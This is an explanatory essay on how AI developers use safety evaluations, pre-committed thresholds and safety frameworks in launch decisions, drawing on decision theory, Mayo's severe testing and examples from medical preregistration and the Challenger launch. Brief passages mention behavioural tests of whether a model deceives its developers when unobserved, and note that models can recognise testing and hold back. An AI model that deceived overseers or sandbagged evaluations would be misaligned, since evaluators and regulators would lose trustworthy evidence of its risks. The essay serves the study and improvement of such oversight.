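# Safety evaluations and launch decisions: fixing thresholds in advance

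## What a safety evaluation decides and what a threshold is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases one, its staff run safety evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon, or could do harm through its own actions. The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. It usually publishes a system card alongside the model, which reports the test results and the company's conclusions about safety.

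A company can test a model thoroughly and still launch it on the date it picked before testing began, whatever the results. Many people who work on AI safety therefore want developers to write down in advance which results would lead to which actions. The main objection is that the science of testing is young, and a rule written today may fit next year's model badly.

### Who tests, and who decides

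Companies do much of the testing themselves. Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profit groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and members of the public who collect bounties for finding weaknesses. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine leading developers, and both internal and external testing count towards a company's marks.

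The cheapest tests are sets of knowledge questions. Testers ask the model, for example, why a cell culture has died, and compare its answers with those of specialists. In agent tasks, they give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and see whether it succeeds. Trials with human participants cost far more. Two groups of people without expertise attempt the same task, one with the model and one with only a search engine and textbooks, and the testers measure how much the model helped. In red teaming, a team attacks the safeguards, using every method it knows to get forbidden help from the model. In behavioural tests, testers examine what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its developers when it appears to be unobserved.

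Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) ranks tests of dangerous ability by how close they come to an ideal experiment, in which determined people with no relevant training would try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can substitute a harmless organism or a shorter task. When Karnofsky wrote, most used simple tests such as asking the model questions.

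Every test of ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence of what users will later get the model to do.

The developer decides whether to launch a model. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Governments can intervene after a release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.

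### From acceptable risk to a test score

A developer can set thresholds for risk, capability, or test scores. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates this with a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a specified model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. A test threshold is a score on a particular test that the developer takes to mean that the model has reached or is near a capability threshold.

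Suppose a company worries about biological weapons. In the table below, the ability and the action follow Karnofsky's worked example, but the 1-in-10,000 figure and the test scores are invented.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Releasing the model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people by at most 1 in 10,000. |
| Capability threshold | The model can advise a college-educated person with about $50,000, six months and no special expertise so well that an attempt has more than a 10% chance of success. |
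| Test threshold | The model answers 50% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. Specialists average 65%. |
| Action | The company releases the model only if determined users reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and stores it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Until it can do both, it holds the model back. |

The company is relying on two inferences. The first is that a model scoring below 50% cannot yet stand in for an expert adviser, and the second is that releasing such a model adds less than the acceptable risk. Either can be wrong, but the second is especially hard to check because it depends on how many people would try and what else would stop them. OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several participants in discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit had the same trouble translating between risk thresholds and capability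 thresholds.

Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but most developers start from capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, and no such records exist for AI. The Forum also treats the computing power used in training as a first filter at best, since small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless.

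The gap between 50% and the specialists' 65% is the safety margin. It allows for error in the test and for improvement after release, when users find better prompts and tools. The test is much easier than the job of advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly on it probably cannot do the job. A low score therefore supports a rule-out, which is a conclusion that the model has not reached the capability threshold. A model that does well may still be unable to do the job, so a score of 55% would leave the company without grounds for a rule-out but would not prove the model dangerous. Karnofsky doubts that testers will ever be able to rule out such an ability completely.

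In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) treated a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of agent tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself without human help. The company would also count a model as having a dangerous ability if further training and tools costing less than 1% of the original training could elicit it.

The meaning of "raise" in the first row of the table depends on the baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same advice, the marginal risk of one more may be close to nothing. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. According to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*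 (2025), OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, which has much the same effect.

The example also leaves open the scope of the assessment, meaning which harms, model versions, uses, time period and types of access it covers. A company that tests a model through its own website learns little about what would happen if it published the weights (the files that make up the model), because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

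### The same test, with a threshold and without one

A pre-committed threshold is a level of risk, ability or test score, fixed before testing, that triggers a stated action. The developer records it in a decision rule, a written statement of which action follows each result and who takes it. An evaluation is outcome-confirming if the developer would launch whatever the result, or interprets the result so that the launch goes ahead.

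Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, test their models with the same laboratory questions. Before testing, Alder writes that if its model scores 50% or more, its head of safety will withhold it until a red team has tried for two weeks to extract weapons advice and failed. Birch sets no rule and has announced a launch for 1 June. Both models score 57%. Alder withholds its model, while Birch observes that 57% is below the specialists' average and launches. Birch would have called a score of 40% reassuring, and if the score had been 72%, it would have pointed out that written questions do not measure skill at the laboratory bench. Each argument is reasonable, but Birch launches on 1 June in all three cases.

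Alder may well have delayed a harmless model. METR, then called ARC Evals, raised this worry at the outset in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which warns that evaluators might be unable to build tests that catch early danger signs without constant false alarms. A rigid rule also faces a stronger objection. Alder might discover afterwards that the test questions had leaked into the training data, so that the 57% reflects memory more than ability. If it followed its rule to the letter, it would then hold back a model because of a faulty test.

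The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) addresses both concerns. It recommends thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also warns that no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every risk reliably, and suggests that developers also consider unexpected observations, expert forecasts and information from other companies. Developers can follow both recommendations if the rule can stop a launch but doesn't require one. Alder can promise to hold the model back at 50% without promising to launch it at 49%, which leaves its staff free to be more cautious than the rule. Whether staff should also be free to be less cautious is contested, since Birch used that freedom.

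Birch's conduct has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

A company may run a safety evaluation in bad faith, when its managers have already decided to launch and want a test result to print in the system card. A private decision rule would do little to constrain them, because they could ignore it just as they ignore the result. Someone outside the company has to be able to see the rule and compare it with what the company did.

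The problem may be time pressure. Birch's testers would act on a bad result, but the results don't arrive until 29 May. Repeating a doubtful run takes a week and building a new safeguard takes months, so the team settles every doubt in favour of the launch date. The Frontier Model Forum gives lead time as a reason to set thresholds before development, since measures against biological and cyber risks can take a long time to prepare. Earlier testing would help this team more than a more strictly worded threshold.

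Or the team may be honest and already have a view. It has tested five earlier models and watched this one in training, and it believes the model is well short of dangerous. It tests to find out how far short, and where it might be wrong, which is legitimate. If the team is 95% confident of the result but any other result would stop the launch, the test is worth running and is not outcome-confirming. The difficulty is that a team that expected 40% and got 57% will look hard for flaws in the test, and will often find real ones, whereas it would have accepted 40% without looking for any. Writing the threshold down first takes little effort and lets the team check afterwards whether the result changed its view as much as it had said it should.

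The system card may look the same in all three cases: a score, an explanation and a launch.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. Anthropic put its own into effect on 19 September 2023 and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind the level its models required. The policy focused on catastrophes in which a model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

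A week later ARC Evals published its general account, arguing that a good policy specifies the dangerous abilities that current protections could not handle, the protections themselves, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections lag (including a pause), and how others can check all this. ARC Evals expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and wanted regulation to follow. It also accepted that, as an exception, a developer might carry on if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

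The UK government published its list of practices on 27 October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Leading companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). They also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

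In September 2024 Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, described its general form: if a model has capability X, the developer delays release or development unless risk mitigations Y are in place. He called this an if-then commitment, a term he credits to an earlier paper. He thinks it is attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can agree on what should happen if it does. People who expect the danger soon get safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote have agreed to little more than some testing. He thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.

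Developers publish policies that link thresholds to safeguards and decisions. These policies have various names, but the common term is "safety framework". Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, argues that frameworks should also require safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California has since required large developers to have frameworks, under Senate Bill 53. Companies keep revising their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's as version 3.4.

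### How many developers have one

In December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that five of the nine companies it assessed had frameworks, all on METR's list. It urges the other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish one in full.

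A safety framework does not always include a threshold fixed in advance. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every developer rated scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds deliberately because they stay flexible while the understanding of risk is still developing. xAI, by contrast, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but its framework describes them as thresholds that the company "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it that connects a breach to a release decision.

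## Checking whether any result could change the decision

Before writing any test questions, a team can check whether a safety test could change the launch decision. It names a result that would stop the launch or change its terms, then estimates how likely the test is to produce that result if the model is dangerous. If the team cannot name such a result, the launch does not depend on the test. The test is also unlikely to affect the launch of a dangerous model if such a model would hardly ever produce the named result.

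Alder, the invented company that withholds its model if it scores 50% or higher on the laboratory questions, has already specified which result would change its decision. It still needs a rough estimate of how often a model able to advise a weapon-maker would score below 50%. It could get one by having working specialists answer the questions. If one in ten of them scores below 50%, a model with the same ability might be wrongly cleared about as often. Birch doesn't need this estimate, because no score would have changed its launch date.

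*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) puts this step before any work on the test itself, since the decision affects every later design choice. The question in its running example is whether the decision-maker will rely on the evaluation alone or hand the results to experts who weigh them with other evidence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) adds that the results have to reach the people who decide in time to matter. Even then, other priorities may override accurate results, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists as a failure of evaluation.

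### What information is worth to a choice

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning it before choosing than by choosing without it. In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out this value for a company bidding on a contract. The paper is reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984).

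The lowest bid wins. The company does not know what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of about 0.28. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal one of the unknowns before the company bid. Knowing its own cost would add only about 0.01 to the expected profit. Knowing the rival bid would add about 0.28, which is 27 times as much, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. Knowing the rival bid helps more because the company can go just below it or stay out, whereas knowing its own cost only saves it from taking on work at a loss. Howard treated the gain from the clairvoyant's answer as the upper limit on what any real study of the same question could be worth.

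If the company would make the same bid whatever it learned, the information would add nothing. In a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) derive this result for firms that evaluate AI systems already in use. In their model, engineers can repair a system after an evaluation shows a fault. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, the evaluation is worth nothing, however large or frequent it is, and the firm loses what it spent on testing. They conclude that a firm cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. For a launch, the equivalent of repair capacity is having someone who is willing and authorized to stop or change the launch.

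### Whether the test would have caught the danger

A developer may sincerely intend to act on the result of a test that catches almost nothing. In *Severe Testing*, Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim: the claim must agree with the data, and it would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls the second condition severity. A pass therefore supports the claim "this model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" only if a model that could help would very probably have failed. Mayo (2004) similarly says that when a test detects no error, this is a good indication that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it.

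A red team can work in good faith for a month and still not run a severe test. If its methods would not have drawn the ability out of any model, its failure to find anything means very little. A test also isn't severe if its readers have decided beforehand how to interpret the result. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) repeats a passage in which Mayo says that people do not take evidence seriously if they would find a way to read the data as agreeing with a claim even if the claim were false. Birch fits that description because it had a reassuring argument ready for 40%, 57% and 72%.

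Many Bayesian statisticians reject part of Mayo's account. They hold that once the results are in, all the evidence lies in how probable those results were under each rival hypothesis, so what the test would have shown in other circumstances no longer matters. Mayo replies that this measure can strongly support a claim that nobody has seriously tried to refute, for instance when researchers choose the hypothesis after seeing the data. The dispute is about results already in hand. On either view, a team still planning a test needs to know how often a dangerous model would pass.

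Mayo also objects to comparing only two hypotheses when there are others. In an example she borrows from her opponents, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over it, but does little to rule out that only 30% are white. Safety testers can make the same mistake if they show convincingly that a model cannot write out a complete weapon recipe and then report that it is safe. The model might still be able to solve the one laboratory problem on which an attacker is stuck.

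A test's severity doesn't determine the value of its information. If a company runs a severe test and ignores the result, it has good evidence that played no part in its decision. If it follows the result of a weak test, that result does decide the launch, but a pass gives little reason to think the model is safe.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Launching a safe model gains 1, launching a dangerous one loses 3, and holding a model back gains and loses nothing. Without a test, the firm would launch, because the expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

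The firm can choose between two tests that each pass 95% of safe models. The good test passes 30% of dangerous models, and the weak test passes 90%. Among 1,000 models like this one, 800 would be safe and 200 dangerous.

| | Good test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Dangerous models that pass, out of 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 60 in 820, about 7% | 180 in 940, about 19% |
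| Chance of danger after a fail | 140 in 180, about 78% | 20 in 60, about 33% |
| Expected gain if the firm launches only after a pass | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Worth of the test, compared with launching untested | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Worth of the test if the firm also launches after a fail | 0 | 0 |

With the good test, the firm gains 1 in 76% of cases and loses 3 in 6%, so its expected gain is 0.76 − 0.18 = 0.58. The weak test lets through three times as many dangerous models, which reduces the expected gain to 0.76 − 0.54 = 0.22, only 0.02 more than launching without a test. A perfect test, the counterpart of Howard's clairvoyant, would raise the expected gain to 0.80, so it would be worth 0.60. If the firm launches even after a fail, it launches all 1,000 models, and its expected gain is 0.20 with either test or none, before subtracting the cost of any test.

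Passing the weak test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 19%. A developer could truthfully report in a system card that the model passed and that 95% of safe models pass, and readers would still learn almost nothing about whether it is dangerous. The informative figure is the share of dangerous models that pass, but this is much harder to measure because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous to try the test on. That share also rises when elicitation is weak.

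Whether a test can change the decision also depends on the firm's starting estimate of the danger. With these gains and losses, launching is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below 25%. A fail on the weak test raises the firm's estimate from 20% to 33%, which is enough to stop the launch. If the firm had started from 10%, the same fail would have raised its estimate only to 18%, and launching would still have been right. The weak test can change a sensible firm's choice only if its starting estimate is between about 14% and 26%, compared with about 2% and 51% for the good test. A firm that launches after a fail may therefore be acting in good faith, because the test may have been too weak to justify stopping the launch. The firm could have found that out by doing this calculation before paying for the test.

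The example also probably understates the harm. Developers' frameworks cover events that could kill thousands of people, and few would weigh the harm from such an event at only three times the gain from a launch. If launching a dangerous model lost 13, the firm should hold the model back even after a pass on the good test, because the remaining 7% chance of danger would be too high. If it lost 1,000, a pass could justify launching only if the test let through fewer than about 4 in every 1,000 dangerous models. For harms on that scale, a test can fail the check in the opposite way, because even the best possible result would not justify a launch.

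Rough estimates of these inputs are useful, even though nobody knows them to the nearest percentage point and a firm that wanted to launch could choose values that favor launching. Without an estimate of whether its test would catch seven in ten dangerous models or only one in ten, a team doesn't know whether it is running the good test or the weak one.

### How rare harms weaken a clean result

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of a security firm, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's belief that a model is dangerous. A result is clean if testers send the model a set of harmful requests and get no harmful answer. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence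 either way. In the worked example, a safe model has a 0.95 probability of passing either test. A dangerous model has a 0.30 probability of passing the good test and a 0.90 probability of passing the weak one, so the likelihood ratios for a pass are about 0.32 and 0.95.

Kaur compares a riskier model with one that gives harmful answers half as often, and tests both with 520 requests, the size of the public test set AdvBench. If the riskier model answers harmfully once in 100 requests, it is about 0.07 times as likely as the safer model to give no harmful answers in the test. A clean result should then lower a 20% suspicion that the tested model is the riskier one to about 2%. If the rate is once in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the suspicion drops only to 16%. At once in 100,000, the suspicion stays at 20%, since both models would almost always produce a clean result.

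More requests help, but the number needed rises as the harm becomes rarer. Cutting the odds of the riskier model by a factor of ten takes 458 requests when the rate is 1 in 100 and about 460,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them large enough for common kinds of harmful answer but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The formula assumes the requests are independent, so a set with many near-duplicates has less power than its size suggests. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

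A better method of attack can provide more evidence than a longer list of requests. Suppose a red team can extract forbidden help from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the model being tested, that one attempt lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. By Kaur's figures, a fixed set of requests would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence when the riskier model answers harmfully once in 1,000. If the red team would succeed against 90% of both dangerous and safe models, its result provides no evidence about which kind this one is. Developers who report only an attack's success rate leave out the comparison between dangerous and safe models needed to interpret it. More attempts don't guarantee a severe test either if a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, which Kaur notes that models can already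 do.

### Tests that inform other decisions

Many people who run evaluations would say that this check is too narrow. A company may have good reasons to treat a launch as settled and still want to know where its model is weak. From the test results, it can learn which safeguards to strengthen, what to watch for after release, and what to fix in the next model, and the public can learn what risks the model poses.

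The worked example partly supports them. Suppose the firm will launch whatever the test shows, but can add close monitoring of users at a cost of 0.5, which would catch enough misuse to cut the loss from a dangerous model from 3 to 1. Without a test, the monitoring costs more than it is expected to save, but after a fail on the good test it is worth adding. The good test is then worth 0.19, half of what it was worth when a fail stopped the launch. The weak test, used in the same way, is worth 0.01.

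*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) asks companies to test a model both before and after they add safety measures, because the two results together can show which safeguards it needs. If the model has a dangerous ability and still assists with dangerous requests after the measures are added, the company needs stronger measures before any release. If the model has the ability but the measures stop it from assisting, the company has to make sure that attackers cannot get around them and protect the model's weights from theft. Testing only after mitigation would not show that these protections are needed.

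Tests early in development usually inform a decision other than whether to launch. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a case where the head of product development at RobotCorp, a company, must decide whether to keep paying for safety controls and evidence, while the decision to deploy comes at a later review. Results that could not stop a launch may well lead a company to stop or redirect this spending, and a test's designers should judge the test by whether its results could do that.

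After release, the value of a test again depends on what the firm can do with the result. Zhang and Esposito consider a firm that can repair only one of two possible faults. Knowing which fault is worse is then worth the difference between them. They also followed a real AI system that conducts job interviews, and found that its measured reliability rose between March and August 2026 while the firm was evaluating it. They note that this doesn't show the evaluations caused the rise, because there was no comparable system without them. The system also changed between recorded updates, enough that an evaluation lost much of its value after about five weeks, though that figure is imprecise. A company that justifies a pre-launch test as a baseline for monitoring therefore has to keep testing.

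The public case is strongest when someone outside the company can act on the result. A company that puts the chance of danger at 1% would be right, on the numbers above, to launch even after a fail on the good test. A regulator who puts it at 20% would want to stop the model after the same fail, and the US government showed with Anthropic's Fable 5 that it can suspend a model already on sale. Customers can also decline to buy the model. The test may therefore be worth running for regulators and customers even when it is worth nothing to the company, provided the company publishes the result in time for them to act and in enough detail for them to judge how severe the test was.

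A test that cannot change the launch decision is still useful if its result could change another decision. The team should be able to name which safeguard, monitoring plan, design change or outside decision would be different after a bad result and who would change it, and to estimate the chance that the test would reveal the problem. "We will learn something" is not enough if the safeguards are already final and nobody has time to alter them. Research is a partial exception, because scientists often cannot say in advance what they will do with a finding, so a company may reasonably fund exploratory tests.

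A company should name such a test after the decision it serves. It can call the test a safeguard evaluation, a monitoring baseline or exploratory research, and can report a severe result as evidence about the model. The evaluation is still outcome-confirming with respect to the launch, so the company should not present it as a condition the model had to meet. Birch could honestly write in its system card that it used the laboratory questions to decide how closely to monitor biology conversations, and that no score would have delayed the release. If it wrote instead that it had released the model after a safety evaluation, most readers would assume that a bad score would have stopped the release.

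## What fixing criteria in advance has done in medicine, psychology and engineering

Birch's staff could find any score reassuring because nobody had written down which scores would count as bad. Medical researchers long had the same freedom. In a drug trial they record many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and if they can choose afterwards which to present as the result, they will often find an encouraging one. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one of 20 independent measures.

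Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a measure of success after they see the results. Beforehand, they list their measures in a public, dated register and name the primary outcome, the one they will use to judge the treatment.

### Declaring the outcome before the result

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened when trial registration became normal. They collected the 55 large trials of drugs and supplements against heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, counting a trial as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year.

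| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Clear benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Clear harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin also considered whether other changes around 2000 could explain the different results. About the same share of trials used a placebo before and after (60% and 64%), so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results towards benefit if it had any effect. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the change. The Institute also took a direct part in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators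 had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The primary outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but in only 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can usually shift such measurements more easily than it can prevent deaths. This change doesn't account for the whole drop in successes, because among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

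The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later group. In 12 of those 25 trials, investigators reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in almost half the trials, which is not far from the earlier rate.

However, Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its investigators had entered it in the registry before they published, even if the trial had already begun. Twelve of the 25 received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so most of those investigators probably declared their outcomes with the trial already under way. Declaring them at that stage still stops investigators from choosing the most favorable outcome once the results are in, but they could have changed outcomes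 before registering without leaving a trace. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

Psychologists have gone further with the Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan and, before anyone knows the results, decides whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

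The 96% figure is hard to believe. Psychologists commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, so even if every hypothesis had been true and every study had met that target, only about 80% of the results should have been positive. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that Registered Reports reduce the bias that comes from journals rejecting negative results and from researchers trying analyses until one gives a positive result.

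Researchers choose whether to use Registered Reports, which weakens the comparison. If they choose the format for riskier ideas, or to repeat earlier studies that they doubt, its share of positive results would be lower even if everyone in both groups had behaved perfectly. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, tried to reduce this problem by pairing Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary papers, and noted that there was little evidence that the format works as intended.

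In a Registered Report, the researchers fix their plan and the journal promises to publish whatever they find, so they no longer gain much from a positive result. An AI developer that fixes a threshold still gains as much from a launch as it did before. The gap between 96% and 44% therefore probably overstates what a developer could achieve just by writing down its criteria.

### When nobody checks the register

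By 2015, several countries legally required registration, and medical journals had publicly committed themselves to it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this worked. It covered all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes in each paper with those the investigators had declared before the trial began.

Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. Investigators had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that requires authors to declare and explain any change of outcome. Goldacre's team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published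 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship", because the outcomes investigators choose at the start can turn out to be poor or wrong. AI developers make the same argument about fixed thresholds, and it has a lot of merit. But CONSORT allows changes to outcomes, and Goldacre and colleagues had counted every openly declared change as correct reporting. Investigators had declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

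Editors at the *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took one to seven hours per trial. Several editors also called registry entries vague or out of date. They had some grounds for this, since investigators in one trial had three different sets of declared outcomes in force at the same time, though this does not excuse the investigators.

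A more serious criticism is that a discrepancy does not necessarily indicate bias. The *Annals* editors re-examined their own papers and found nothing that would change how doctors should interpret the results. COMPare cannot settle this, because the team recorded each departure from the plan without judging whether it made the treatment look better. The team does cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies. In the eight that examined the effect of switching outcomes, the switching had favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

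Different amounts of supervision may partly explain why the heart trials and COMPare seem to support different conclusions. The Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute oversaw most of its later trials closely and gave Kaplan and Irvin full access to them. Journal editors were responsible for checking the trials in COMPare, but some thought this was the job of the registry or the reader.

### The Challenger launch and the burden of proof

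On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch with seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people who had argued about those seals the night before the launch.

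Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended on a conference call that NASA not launch if the seals were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. One NASA official said he was appalled by this recommendation, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. During that discussion, its senior vice-president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

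Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen more soot behind the seals after the coldest flight than after a warm one, but when NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he didn't have the data. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would all fail, because five of them did not. The evidence was inconclusive, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

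Mulloy could say in his defence that NASA's list of launch conditions did not cover the temperature of the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing a new condition on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones. The new condition might have grounded the shuttle until April. He was right that the 53°F threshold had not been fixed in advance. The engineers had arrived at it that day by taking the temperature of the coldest flight on record.

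The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they might seem. If each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be about an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. None of those flights had taken place in such cold, either.

NASA had fixed some limits in advance, but these failed too. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, said he understood that the booster was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd. He said that such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even if the rocket stood for hours at 100 below zero. Under Mulloy's interpretation, cold weather could hardly ever breach the limit, no matter how it affected the seals.

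In July 1985, after engineers found that hot gas had eroded a backup seal, Mulloy had also imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved the Challenger launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Commission thought these officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

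The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that engineers and managers had found damaged seals on flight after flight, judged the damage acceptable each time by the proper procedures, and gradually widened their idea of what was normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and did not see Mulloy as a man who had ignored the rules.

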